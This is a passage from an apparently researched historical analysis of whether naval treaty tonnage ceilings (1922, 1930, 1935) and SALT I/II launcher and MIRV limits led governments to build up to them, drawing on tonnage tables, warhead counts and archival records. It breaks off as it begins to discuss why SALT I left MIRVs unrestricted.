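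President Herbert Hoover presented the London totals as a large reduction. He said they limited each of the two biggest fleets to about 1,136,000 tons, some 364,000 less than Britain had proposed at Geneva. But the Geneva figure was a negotiating position, and no navy had a fleet of that size. Britain had lowered the number of cruisers it sought from 70 or more to 50, and the British Commonwealth had only 51 in service at the end of 1932, so Britain mostly gave up cruisers it had hoped to build.

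The best official comparison dates from June 1935, eighteen months before the totals took effect. The First Lord gave Parliament the figures for Britain and Japan (Hansard, 1935), which the table lists beside the treaty ceilings.

| | Ceiling for end of 1936 (tons) | Built, June 1935 (tons) | Building (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, heavy cruisers | 108,400 | 107,800 | 0 |
| Japan, light cruisers | 100,450 | 78,225 | 42,500 |
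| Japan, destroyers | 105,500 | 73,168 | 10,944 |
| Japan, submarines | 52,700 | 59,474 | 17,000 |
| Britain, heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 143,970 | 0 |
| Britain, light cruisers | 192,200 | 92,560 | 81,600 |
| Britain, destroyers | 150,000 | 80,179 | 24,515 |
| Britain, submarines | 52,700 | 45,624 | 6,570 |

Japan had all twelve of its permitted heavy cruisers and was within 600 tons of its limit. Britain had all fifteen of its permitted ships and was within 3,000 tons. The British figures exclude the three remaining ships of the Hawkins class, whose 7.5-inch guns made them heavy cruisers under the treaty. Including them, Britain had 173,400 tons of heavy cruisers, so it had to scrap, convert or rearm the three ships before the deadline. Britain's submarines, including those under construction, came to 52,194 tons, about 500 tons below the limit.

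Tonnage in the other categories matches the ceilings less closely. The return omits cruisers over 16 years old, destroyers over 12 and submarines over 13, which makes both navies look smaller than they were, especially in destroyers. Japan's submarines were already over the ceiling, so it would have to dispose of some by the end of 1936. Its light cruisers would also exceed their ceiling once it finished the five it was building, unless it retired older ones. Those five had an average declared tonnage of 8,500, the unrealistic figure announced for the Mogami class. Hoffman believes Japan understated the tonnage of some new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. Such false figures let Japan have bigger ships within its share, but did not let it have more of them.

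When the deadline came, Britain used the treaty's escape clause. Sir Samuel Hoare told Parliament on 17 December 1936 that the government intended to keep five over-age cruisers that were due for scrapping, because the international situation had worsened (Hansard, 1936). The United States had agreed not to object, and Hoare expected Japan to agree as well. The U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage*, a file of diplomatic letters from that year, covers arrangements for all three navies to keep ships in this way. Governments evidently found the cruiser and submarine totals restrictive enough to want relief from them.

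### American slack and "treaty strength"

The American navy had the most unused tonnage. U.S. Naval Institute (1966) reports that at the end of 1933 the treaties allowed it 1,186,000 tons and it had 1,038,660. But 288 of its 372 ships were over-age, including nearly all its destroyers and submarines. Its modern ships totaled 708,550 tons.

The allowance of 1,186,000 tons is somewhat misleading. It adds up the ceilings for each type of ship, counting capital ships at the Washington treaty's 525,000 tons. But the London treaty barred the United States from starting new capital ships until 1937 and made it dispose of three old ones, which left its battle fleet at about 460,000 tons, by Hoover's figure. The country therefore could not legally build about 65,000 tons of the apparent gap. Even excluding that tonnage, the modern fleet was more than 400,000 tons short.

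Congress repeatedly declined to close the gap. In July 1930, while debating the London treaty, the Senate voted down a resolution from Walsh that favoured substantially completing the permitted cruisers, carriers, destroyers and submarines by the end of 1936. In May 1932 the Senate voted 44 to 21 for a bill to build up to treaty strength, but the House never acted on it. Hoover asked for no new ships during his presidency, according to Hoffman. This began to change in 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt took $238 million from a fund meant to relieve unemployment and spent it on 32 naval vessels.

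The Vinson-Trammell Act followed on 27 March 1934. The U.S. Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934) set the navy's size "at the limit prescribed by" the naval treaties. It authorised an aircraft carrier of about 15,000 tons, 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines, all to replace older vessels, and allowed further replacements whenever the treaties did. It also allowed enough aircraft for "a treaty navy". An encyclopedia entry, *The Vinson-Trammel Act*, puts the programme at 102 ships over eight years.

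In his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, Roosevelt (1934) played down the bill's importance. He said that it approved building "up to and not beyond" the treaty limits but provided no money, and that later Congresses would decide whether to carry it out. He also hoped that the next conference would agree on further reductions. Congress had tied the American goal to the treaty ceiling even if the ceiling changed, and the act let the president suspend construction to comply with a lower limit, except on ships already being built when it passed.

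No other law of the period turned a maximum into a goal so openly. It is harder to say whether the ceiling caused the building. The London totals had been in force for more than three years, and the carrier total for more than ten, before Congress acted to fill them. By 1934 unemployment had made shipbuilding attractive, the old destroyers were wearing out, and the Japanese fleet was newer. Once the treaties lapsed, Congress went past their limits, and in May 1938 it raised the permitted strength of the fleet by about 23 per cent. Naval Gazing argues that the limits nevertheless helped navies by giving them "a strength target to build up to", which they could cite to their governments when money was short. In the American case, the ceiling probably influenced the size of the programme more than the decision to start one.

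By July 1937 all three fleets were close to the old totals. The table uses fleet figures that the US Navy Department published that month, as reported in Papers Past's *The Leading Navies* (1937). The first column adds the 1922 ceilings for capital ships and carriers to the 1930 ceilings for everything else.

| | Sum of the ceilings (tons) | Fleet in July 1937 (tons) | Fleet as a share of the ceilings |
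|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,186,200 | 1,083,330 | 91% |
| British Commonwealth | 1,201,700 | 1,216,398 | 101% |
| Japan | 763,050 | 745,604 | 98% |

These comparisons are rough because the treaties had expired seven months earlier and the fleet figures don't separate modern ships from old ones. The American total had risen by only about 45,000 tons since 1933, while the number of ships had fallen from 372 to 325. This suggests that most of the new ships had replaced old ones, as intended under the 1934 act.

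### Germany's 35 per cent

Germany was not a party to the Washington and London treaties. The Versailles treaty had limited its navy to six armoured ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and had banned it from having submarines. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength if it also observed the Washington and London restrictions on ships. Thirty-five per cent of the British totals above is about 420,000 tons.

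The new ceiling was far above the existing German fleet. Papers Past's *Navies of the World* (1935), which summarises an official British return from that March, lists five German pocket battleships, six cruisers and 16 destroyers, built or under construction. Germany would have needed about 17 cruisers to reach 35 per cent of the British allowance of 50.

The agreement made a larger German fleet legal, but it did not start German rearmament. Germany had laid down the battleship Gneisenau before the two governments signed, and Hitler ordered submarines in 1935 in defiance of Versailles. Germany was still well short of 35 per cent in completed surface ships when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, so for most of the time it was in force, the limit was too high to hold back the surface fleet.

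### What the capital-ship limits removed

The Washington treaty had its largest direct effect on battleships and battlecruisers. By Walsh's count, the United States destroyed 30 of them, worth about $300 million. Eleven were still under construction (seven battleships and four battlecruisers), and 19 were older ships. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 31 ships totaling 800,000 tons, 15 of them unfinished. Its higher count of unfinished ships may include some that the treaty let the navy complete or convert.

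The Institute's article also claims that no other signatory made a comparable sacrifice. That is true of modern ships under construction, because the United States had the biggest programme to give up, but it is less true of older ships. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, a brief article on a military website, counts 30 old British capital ships scrapped under the treaties, compared with 28 American and 13 Japanese.

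The 1930 London treaty removed nine more capital ships from the battle fleets (five British, three American and one Japanese), although each of these three navies could keep one, disarmed, for training. It also extended the pause in construction to the end of 1936, except for France and Italy, which could still build the replacements the 1922 treaty allowed them.

How much building the limits prevented depends on what legislatures would have funded. Before the Washington conference, the General Board had proposed battle fleets of a million tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, nearly twice what the treaty allowed. But Congress had already rejected President Woodrow Wilson's plan to double the 1916 building programme and had slowed work on the ships it had approved. The British cabinet had decided in August 1919 to halt construction in progress. Even without the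 treaty, some of the cancelled ships would probably never have entered service.

For the same reason, $300 million is a poor measure of the money saved. It is the value of the ships destroyed, and taxpayers had already spent most of that money. The saving was the cost of finishing and running those ships, minus whatever navies then spent on other types. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the other powers moved money and shipyard capacity from capital ships to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

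The treaty itself encouraged a similar shift toward aircraft carriers. Article IX (text from ibiblio) let each power convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States turned two into the Lexington and the Saratoga. Hoffman thinks they existed only because of the treaty, since all three large navies would have preferred battleships.

What happened after the pause suggests that it had held back some building. By July 1937 Britain was building five battleships and the United States two. Both were also reacting to Germany, Italy and Japan, so the end of the limits explains only part of this building.

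### Japan's gains and its exit

American critics of the treaties thought Japan had benefited from the restraint of some other navies. Walsh wrote that the United States was "lulled into sleep" by the idea of setting an example, while its rivals built in every category that was still unrestricted. The U.S. Naval Institute called the result "unilateral naval disarmament". The cruiser figures for 1927 support the critics' main factual point, that Japan had overtaken a U.S. Navy that was supposed to be much larger.

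Hoffman, who was arguing for a new naval agreement with the Soviet Union, reads the same figures differently. He says Japan gained on the United States in the categories that had no ceiling, until the London treaty stopped it from gaining more. In 1930 and 1931, Japanese building programmes fell to their lowest level since the war. By his figures, Japan had 79,000 tons of carriers in 1936, close to its limit of 81,000, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its limit of 135,000. Braisted likewise thinks the London treaty mainly benefited the US Navy by making Japan halt or sharply cut its construction while the Americans could catch up.

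The two sides disagree mostly about what Congress would have done without a treaty. If the agreements made Americans complacent, they account for part of Japan's gain. Hoffman correctly replies that Congress was already cutting naval budgets before 1922, which makes complacency at most a secondary cause. At the London conference, Admiral William Pratt, the leading American naval adviser, accepted a higher ratio for Japan partly because he calculated that Congress would not pay to reach the old 5:5:3 ratio by 1936 anyway.

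Japan's conduct is strong evidence that the totals restrained it. Its navy believed it needed 70 per cent of American strength to win in home waters, and the Washington treaty had allowed it 60 per cent in capital ships. In 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and began designing battleships of more than 60,000 tons. At the London conference that opened in 1935, it asked for equality in cruisers and smaller ships and the abolition of battleships and carriers. When Britain and the United States refused to change the ratios, the Japanese delegation walked out, and the remaining powers gave up limits on total tonnage. Japan laid down the first of its new battleships, the Yamato, in 1937, after the treaties had expired.

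Navies built up to their treaty totals when they wanted more ships than the treaty allowed and their governments would pay for them. The Japanese and British navies did this with heavy cruisers. Both had programmes or ambitions beyond the ceiling, so it was probably restraining them when they reached it. The United States stayed below its totals the longest, and for more than a decade Congress did not treat an allowance as a reason to build. Congress began to do so in 1934. By then, public works money and a rival's newer fleet had given it other reasons to build, and much of the navy needed replacing.

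## What happened to launchers and warheads under SALT

The Soviet Union ended the 1970s with slightly fewer missile launchers than SALT I had allowed it in 1972. But its strategic warheads rose from 2,550 at the end of 1972 to 10,212 at the end of 1986, according to *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), a compilation for the Natural Resources Defense Council. The United States had begun multiplying its own warheads a few years earlier.

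### The submarine trade-in

Under SALT I's trade-in rule, the Soviet Union had to retire 210 older launchers to go from 740 submarine launchers to 950. If all 210 came from its 1,618 ICBM launchers, the figure in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the total stayed the same:

740 + 1,618 = 950 + 1,408 = 2,358

The Soviet Union used its whole allowance of submarine launchers. It had 950 of them and 1,398 ICBM launchers on 1 November 1978, according to a count the two governments later agreed on (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979). The total of 2,348 was ten fewer than SALT I had permitted.

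Most of the growth was under way before the agreement. The starting figure of 740 was far above the number in service because, according to a NATO paper, SALT I also counted launchers under construction or fitting out. Norris and Cochran list only 287 strategic warheads on Soviet submarines at the end of 1970, when each missile carried one warhead. About two-thirds of the increase from 287 to 950 therefore fell within the starting allowance, and the trade-in rule applied only to the last 210 launchers.

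American officials expected the Soviet navy to keep adding missile submarines if nothing stopped it. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of signing, put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines in five years, with more than 1,000 missiles (about 1,300 if each submarine carried 16). SALT I stopped it at 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The forecast assumed that the Soviet navy would keep building at the same rate, which it may not have planned to do. But the limit probably did hold the force back, since the force had been growing fast and stopped exactly at the limit.

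The Soviet Union gave up little in exchange. The obvious launchers to retire were those for the SS-7 and SS-8, ICBMs from the early 1960s. It had 220 of these launchers at their peak, 142 of them at sites with little protection, and it had begun phasing out both types in 1971, the year before the agreement. The rule let it replace missiles it was already discarding with modern ones on submarines.

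The United States never used its own trade-in option. It stayed at 656 submarine launchers and kept the Titan II missiles it would have had to give up, which remained in service into the 1980s. It had no new submarines to put the extra missiles in. According to the briefing notes, the next class, later called Trident, was expected in 1978 or 1979 at the earliest, and the Interim Agreement ran only until 1977.

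### The forces declared in 1979

When American officials prepared for the second round of talks in 1972, they considered capping each side's launchers and bombers at the American level of about 2,200, the Soviet level of about 2,500, or a lower level of about 1,500, according to *SALT II*, an official history by the U.S. Department of Defense. At Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev chose 2,400, which was between the sizes of the two existing forces and closer to the Soviet one.

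Each government declared its forces on 18 June 1979, the day Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II. The table compares those declarations with the treaty's ceilings.

| | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,283 (room for 117) | 2,504 (cut of 104) |
| The same, by the end of 1981 | 2,250 | 2,283 (cut of 33) | 2,504 (cut of 254) |
| MIRVed missiles and bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 (room for 271) | 752 (room for 568) |
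| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 (room for 154) | 752 (room for 448) |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 (room for 270) | 608 (room for 212) |

The overall ceilings required cuts, mostly by the Soviet Union. The ceilings on MIRVs covered the missiles with the most warheads, and both sides could still add more of these. The Soviet Union could scrap 254 old single-warhead missiles, replace others with 448 MIRVed ones, and have many more warheads than before.

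In 1974 Ford said the United States had an obligation to stay up to the ceiling of 2,400. Four and a half years later it was 117 short, and even that count overstated its working force. SALT II counted weapons in storage, and Norris and Cochran report that these included several hundred B-52 bombers sitting unused at an air base in Arizona. The United States could have made the 33 cuts SALT II required from those bombers, without losing a working aircraft. Despite Ford's statement, the ceiling did not lead the United States to build up its total.

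The Soviet Union does not seem to have made its larger cuts, since the treaty never came into force. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) gives yearly counts of Soviet ICBMs from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The total stayed at 1,398 from 1980 to 1984. With those ICBMs and about 160 bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap more than a quarter of its submarine launchers to meet the ceiling of 2,250.

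### How MIRVs multiplied the warheads

MIRVs multiplied warhead numbers by different amounts depending on the missile. An American Minuteman II carried one warhead and a Minuteman III up to three. The submarine-launched Poseidon carried about nine on average. The Soviet SS-17 carried four and the SS-19 six, while the much larger SS-18 carried eight at first and later ten.

The missile field at Dombarovsky in Russia, which had 64 SS-18s at full deployment, shows the effect. SALT barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, so SS-18s went into silos built for the previous heavy missile, the SS-9, most of which carried a single warhead.

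- With SS-9s: 64 launchers × 1 warhead = 64 warheads
- With SS-18s: 64 launchers × 10 warheads = 640 warheads

The second figure is a maximum, because about 30 of the country's 308 SS-18s carried one very large warhead instead of ten smaller ones. Under SALT the field counted as 64 launchers before and after the change.

American analysts worried about this because it reduced the number of missiles needed to attack every American ICBM silo. An attacker who wanted to be fairly sure of destroying a silo would aim two warheads at it, so attacking all 1,054 would take 2,108 warheads. The Soviet Union didn't have that many missiles, but with ten warheads on each, it needed only about 210. Podvig's figures from Soviet flight tests suggest that for most of the 1980s the missiles were too inaccurate for such an attack, but American intelligence believed otherwise at the time.

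The next table shows how much the number of warheads grew. The ICBM rows are calculated from missile counts in Podvig and in Norris and Cochran, with each missile carrying its usual full load. Some older missiles released three warheads that could not be aimed separately, and each set of three counts as one warhead. The last three rows are Pentagon totals, reprinted in Norris and Cochran, that also include warheads on submarines and bombers.

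| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM warheads, 1970, before MIRVs | 1,040 | 1,470 |
| ICBM warheads, 1979 | 2,140 | 4,410 |
| ICBM warheads, 1985 | 2,110 | 6,110 |
| All strategic warheads, January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| All strategic warheads, January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| All strategic warheads, January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

Norris and Cochran consider the Pentagon totals too low for both countries. Their own end-of-year figures for the Soviet Union are 4,005 in 1976, 5,517 in 1978, 7,488 in 1980 and 9,553 in 1984. These may be somewhat high, since Norris and Cochran assume that Soviet MIRVed missiles carried as many warheads as they could.

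Most of the growth in US warheads came earlier, and at sea. Before Poseidon, the country's 656 submarine missiles counted as 656 warheads. By the late 1970s it still had 656 submarine launchers, but they held 496 Poseidons and 160 older missiles, with about 4,600 warheads in total.

Both sides substituted warheads for launchers, but the launcher ceilings did not start this. The first Minuteman IIIs went on alert in August 1970 and the first Poseidons went to sea in March 1971, more than a year before SALT I. Soviet designers began work on all three of their MIRVed ICBMs in 1969 and 1970. The ceilings may have encouraged both sides to fit MIRVs to more of their missiles, since they could not add launchers, but both would have had MIRVs anyway.

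SALT II's limits on warheads per missile were loose. A state could have stayed within the limit of 1,320 missiles and bombers and still had almost 17,000 warheads, by putting ten on each of 820 ICBMs, 14 on each of 380 submarine missiles and 28 cruise missiles on each of 120 bombers. The Soviet strategic arsenal of 1986 was much smaller than that. The limit of ten per ICBM may have mattered more for the SS-18, whose next version also carried ten when it entered service in 1988.

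### Why the Soviet Union stopped at 818

The Soviet Union came within two of the SALT II ceiling of 820 MIRVed ICBMs. Podvig's list for 1985 contains 308 SS-18s, 360 SS-19s and 150 SS-17s, or 818 in total, and Norris and Cochran give the same numbers at full deployment. The total includes the 30 or so SS-18s with one warhead, because SALT II counted a launcher as MIRVed if its type of missile had been tested with MIRVs. Podvig's figures for 1979 add up to 608, the same number the Soviet government declared that June.

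The Soviet MIRVed missile force ended up two short of its ceiling, but the number of available silos may have determined its size. Podvig lists 818 silos that the Soviet Union had rebuilt by 1979 to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. At that time, 60 of them still held an older missile whose warheads could not be aimed separately. By 1985, SS-19s had replaced the older missiles in those 60 silos, and the number of rebuilt silos was still 818. The MIRVed force stopped growing when it had filled them.

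Rebuilding hundreds of silos takes years, so much of that work must have come before the treaty. Negotiators may have chosen 820 because it fitted the Soviet programme, or Soviet planners may have known which numbers were under discussion and adjusted the last part of the programme to match. Podvig thinks the cost of converting silos apparently limited the deployment of these missiles, and that arms-control agreements were not necessarily a constraint.

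An earlier Soviet plan supports him. During a dispute over nuclear strategy in the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners set a goal of 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and planned to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. In 1985 the force had about 6,100, or about 6,450 counting every warhead on the older multiple-warhead missiles. The Soviet Union therefore came close to a target it had chosen years before anyone proposed a limit of 820. However, the planners were working while SALT I was under negotiation, and they may have assumed they could not build many more silos.

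The freeze on ICBM launchers probably restricted the Soviet Union. In 1985 it deployed 99 SS-25s, a new single-warhead missile carried on trucks, and removed 100 old SS-11s. Norris and Cochran write that it retired the SS-11s to compensate for the new missiles. It gave up very little by doing so, because by Podvig's account those SS-11s had been in their silos without warheads. But the Soviet Union kept its total at 1,398 or 1,397 launchers every year from 1980 to 1990 while replacing many of the missiles, and planners who were free to add launchers would have had no reason to do that.

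### How the United States passed 1,320

The United States approached the MIRV ceilings as its Trident submarines entered service, each with 24 missiles. In 1979 it had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and 496 MIRVed submarine missiles, 16 on each of 31 submarines. Six Trident submarines would raise the total from 1,046 to 1,190, and a seventh would raise it to 1,214, above the ceiling of 1,200.

On 10 June 1985 the White House announced that it would dismantle an older but still working submarine to stay within the unratified treaty's limit. The navy deactivated USS Sam Rayburn that September, which brought the total down to 1,198.

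The next year Reagan abandoned SALT II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists his reasons: the Soviet Union had deployed a second new type of ICBM (the SS-25), had more launchers and bombers than the treaty allowed, and was encrypting data from its missile tests. The navy still retired two more old submarines at the end of 1986, and by then it had eight Tridents. The American count of MIRVed missiles was:

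550 + (28 × 16) + (8 × 24) = 1,190

The limit of 1,320 left room for 130 bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The United States had declared three such bombers in 1979, and it broke the limit late in 1986 by equipping a 131st. By the end of 1989 it had deployed 1,600 air-launched cruise missiles, according to Norris and Cochran.

American forces had thus grown from 1,049 to the ceiling of 1,320 in seven years, but with weapons that the government had wanted before it signed. Christman, an army officer who had served on the National Security Council staff, notes in *The Selling of SALT* (1979) that Soviet negotiators tried at various times to restrict the Trident submarine and the air-launched cruise missile, and that American negotiators successfully resisted. He counted this as an argument for the treaty. It also suggests that the American side bargained for limits that left enough room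 for its own programmes.

### The charge that the ceilings licensed a build-up

Critics objected to the high ceilings as soon as the Vladivostok terms were known. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), welcomed a limit on the total number of missiles and bombers but thought restraints on their quality were "almost non-existent". They calculated that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 land-based warheads to 6,700 or more by 1985. They were also troubled by reported American plans to put 288 large new missiles on twelve Trident submarines. They proposed that both sides gradually eliminate land-based missiles.

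Their forecast was good. The Soviet Union had about 6,100 ICBM warheads in 1985, with fewer MIRVed missiles than forecast but more warheads on each. They had shown that the agreement would permit a build-up of this size, but not that it would cause one.

By 1979 critics could also point to the record of SALT I. *SALT I Revisited*, published that year by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, collected the assurances that officials had given the Senate in 1972. Melvin Laird, then secretary of defense, had said the agreement applied "brakes to the momentum of Soviet strategic missile deployments". A member of the American delegation had doubted that the Soviet Union would put MIRVs on all its SS-9s. Two years later the Soviet Union began deploying four new ICBMs, three of them with MIRVs.

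The institute also complained about the SS-19. SALT I had barred converting light missiles into heavy ones, but it limited silo size more clearly than missile size, and the two sides had never agreed on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced its own, which would have ruled out any missile significantly larger than the SS-11. The Soviet Union then replaced SS-11s with SS-19s that were more than 60 per cent larger in volume.

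From this record the Heritage Foundation concluded that the Soviet Union had used the agreements as "instruments for legitimizing the strategic buildup already initiated". On this view, the ceilings gave legal cover to a build-up they had not caused, and American officials then promised a slowdown that the terms did not require. Laird was roughly right about launchers but wrong about the warheads on them.

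The Pentagon's history records a stronger charge, that SALT "exacerbated" the arms race by allowing more launchers and leaving MIRVs unrestricted. The claim about launchers is weak, since the American total rose only from about 2,200 in 1972 to 2,283 in 1979 and the Soviet total stayed at about 2,500. The point about MIRVs is more convincing, because a launcher limit makes each launcher more valuable and gives both sides a reason to load it with more warheads.

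Christman's essay addressed opponents' charge of "arms legitimation". He replied that SALT II covered bombers, which SALT I had not, that it would force the Soviet Union to dismantle working weapons, and that it put separate limits on the most dangerous missiles. He added that equal totals would make it easier to agree on reductions later. He also quoted Jan Lodal's view that the balance of the mid-1980s would depend much more on each side's weapons programmes than on arms-control agreements. Lodal's view is a fair defence against the claim that SALT II would weaken the United States, but it also implies that the treaty would not restrain either side much.

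Other opponents feared instead that SALT would lull the United States into neglecting the weapons it was still allowed to build, much as Walsh believed the naval treaties had done. Christman, however, blamed the low spending of the 1970s mainly on public reaction to the Vietnam War.

### What the forecasts predicted without limits

American intelligence forecasts, which Podvig compares with Soviet documents, allow a test of Ford's claim that forces would have grown larger without the limits.

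| Forecast | Soviet ICBM warheads predicted |
|---|---|
| 1974, low | About 7,000 by the mid-1980s |
| 1974, high | 14,000 by the mid-1980s |
| 1975 to 1979 | 6,500 to 9,000 |
| 1981 and 1982, assuming no compliance with SALT II | About 10,000 by 1988 |

Comparing the 1974 forecasts with the 6,100 warheads of 1985 suggests that the agreements prevented almost 8,000 warheads if the high forecast is used, and fewer than 1,000 if the low one is. The lower figure is well within the error of any such estimate. Defenders of the Vladivostok accord could choose either figure, and nobody outside the Soviet government could tell which was closer to the truth.

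The Soviet planners' own goal was 6,200 to 6,500 warheads, a little below the lowest forecast of 1974 and less than half the highest. Podvig believes that American analysts assumed a programme that had grown steadily for two decades would keep growing, when it was approaching a level set years earlier.

The forecast of 1981 and 1982 is the most useful because it assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore the treaty. The United States abandoned SALT II in 1986, and in 1988 the Soviet Union had about 6,260 ICBM warheads, nearly 4,000 fewer than predicted. The test is imperfect because the Soviet Union apparently kept observing the limit on total launchers voluntarily, but that limit would have allowed many more warheads. The Soviet Union could have put MIRVed missiles in its remaining silos, but its MIRVed ICBMs fell from 818 in 1986 to 744 in 1990.

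The forecasts do not support the claim that SALT held back a much larger build-up of land-based warheads. The claim is more convincing for submarine missiles, whose number stopped at exactly 950 after rapid building. It may also hold for some mobile missiles. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union planned to deploy about 260 of a truck-mounted ICBM, the SS-16, by 1985, but it agreed to give the missile up during the SALT II talks. The treaty may be only part of the reason, because Podvig reports that the Soviet Union already considered the SS-16 unsatisfactory.

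## What government records say about why states built to the limits

Minutes, memoranda and recorded telephone calls sometimes show why a government stopped building where it did, which a count of ships or missiles cannot. American archives hold many such records for both the naval treaties and SALT, and they contain evidence of five motives. A government may want parity with a rival. A military service may cite the treaty allowance when it asks the legislature for money. A president may promise new weapons to officers whose support he needs for ratification. Officials may start a weapon to trade it away later, or they may keep a technology ready in case the treaty ends. The first two motives can turn the ceiling itself into a goal, while the other three mostly add weapons that the treaty does not limit.

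### Parity with a rival

The US Navy's General Board argued for large cruisers mostly by comparison with Britain. In 1921 it wanted a navy equal to the British and twice the size of the Japanese, according to Braisted, because it thought the two might fight the United States together. It also held that equal navies would still leave Britain stronger at sea, because Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships it could convert into cruisers. The Board therefore regarded equality in warships as a minimum and wanted ships that could operate without bases.

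The Washington treaty reinforced this last requirement because Article XIX barred the United States from building new fortifications or naval facilities in the western Pacific. Price (1989) explains in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* that a ship that was damaged or short of fuel would then have nowhere to go before it met the Japanese fleet near the Philippines. The Board therefore asked for a cruising radius of at least 10,000 nautical miles in every carrier, battleship, cruiser and submarine. Because long range requires a large hull, the treaty's rule on bases pushed American cruisers toward 10,000 tons, as did its tonnage limit. However, the navy had sketched cruisers of that size before either rule existed.

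Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's authority on arms limitation, defended the 8-inch cruiser for years. After the Geneva conference failed in 1927, he helped develop a "yardstick", a formula for comparing cruisers by tonnage, age and guns. Although he insisted on 8-inch guns, Jones rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, since it fired faster and was as effective at normal battle ranges. This high value raised the calculated strength of the British fleet, which had many light cruisers, and therefore the number of heavy cruisers the United States could claim for parity. Leaving age aside, 100,000 tons of British light cruisers would count as 96,000 tons at Jones's value and 80,000 at a value of 0.8. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, later recalled that Jones had once dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

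Britain would accept 18 American heavy cruisers, but the United States had 23 built, building or authorised. At the White House on 11 September 1929, the Board claimed that the British had abandoned the yardstick and that the United States should therefore have at least 21. President Hoover and Stimson disagreed. Three senior officials went to the Board's rooms one after another during the rest of the day. After eight that evening, the Board agreed to accept the total of 339,000 tons that Britain proposed for its own cruisers, but it still wanted 21 heavy cruisers.

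Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, warned that if the Americans took more than 18, Japan would raise its demands beyond what Britain, Australia and New Zealand could accept. Braisted finds no sign in the American naval papers that Jones or the Board seriously considered Japan's probable response while negotiating with the British.

Some American officers doubted that the heavy cruiser was worth the dispute. In January 1930 Captain A. H. Van Keuren, a naval constructor, told the American delegation in London that it was "an artificial type" that sacrificed protection for speed and 8-inch guns. When a delegate asked Jones whether he would prefer a 9,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns, he still chose the 8-inch ship but wanted to keep the option of either gun.

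Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had designed the "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes his reaction to the American conference invitation of 1921: there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet", so he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. At the conference he asked senior officers in Japan about accepting 60 per cent of American strength. They replied that they still wanted 70 per cent, but that a breakdown in the talks would start a building race in which Japan could not match American numbers. Katō told colleagues that the lower ratio was to Japan's advantage because it restricted building by two much stronger powers, including the United States.

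Other officers were furious. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji, another senior naval official, shouted in tears that war with America had begun. The navy then put much of its effort into ships the ratio did not cover. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, writes in a passage quoted by Costlow that the navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. This is good evidence of substitution, but it is a historian's summary, not the wording of a Japanese planning paper.

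### The allowance as an argument for money

By the early 1920s, the General Board was using the treaty to argue for more ships. In April 1923 it complained that the United States had "sunk to a poor second" among naval powers and urged a quick build-up to treaty standards, especially in cruisers. It was evidently applying the 5:5:3 ratio for capital ships to cruisers, which the ratio did not cover.

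The Board also wrote a formal "Naval Policy", which called for a navy "second to none and in conformity with Treaty restrictions". Price reports that the Board cited this policy in its building programmes, but Congress, the president and the State Department never officially recognised it.

Congress seems to have paid more attention to foreign ships than to treaty ratios. It authorised eight heavy cruisers in 1924, after Japan had laid down six and Britain five. After the Geneva conference failed, the Board asked for a five-year programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines at the 5:5:3 ratio, including 25 heavy cruisers. In February 1929 Congress authorised 15 cruisers and one carrier, and allowed the president to suspend the work if a new treaty set lower limits.

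The Board evidently did not expect the ratio alone to persuade politicians. In its April 1929 programme, it argued that steady orders would preserve the shipyards and their skilled workers. It also told the new Hoover administration that modern cruisers showing the flag would help American merchants win foreign markets. Price remarks that none of the Board's members had a degree in economics or had worked in manufacturing.

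A treaty can also weaken a navy's case for money. Costlow reports that Congress hesitated to pay for new ships in the 1920s and 1930s because a later agreement might limit or scrap them. In Britain, the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians were hoping for major reductions. Legislators who expect the next ceiling to be lower have a reason to wait, while those who expect the present one to last can see the unused part of their allowance as a shortage. Congress took the second view in the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, more than ten years after the Board first urged it.

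### Why SALT I left MIRVs free

President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, kept MIRVs out of SALT I, so it did not limit warheads. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces the decision through American memoranda, minutes and telephone transcripts.

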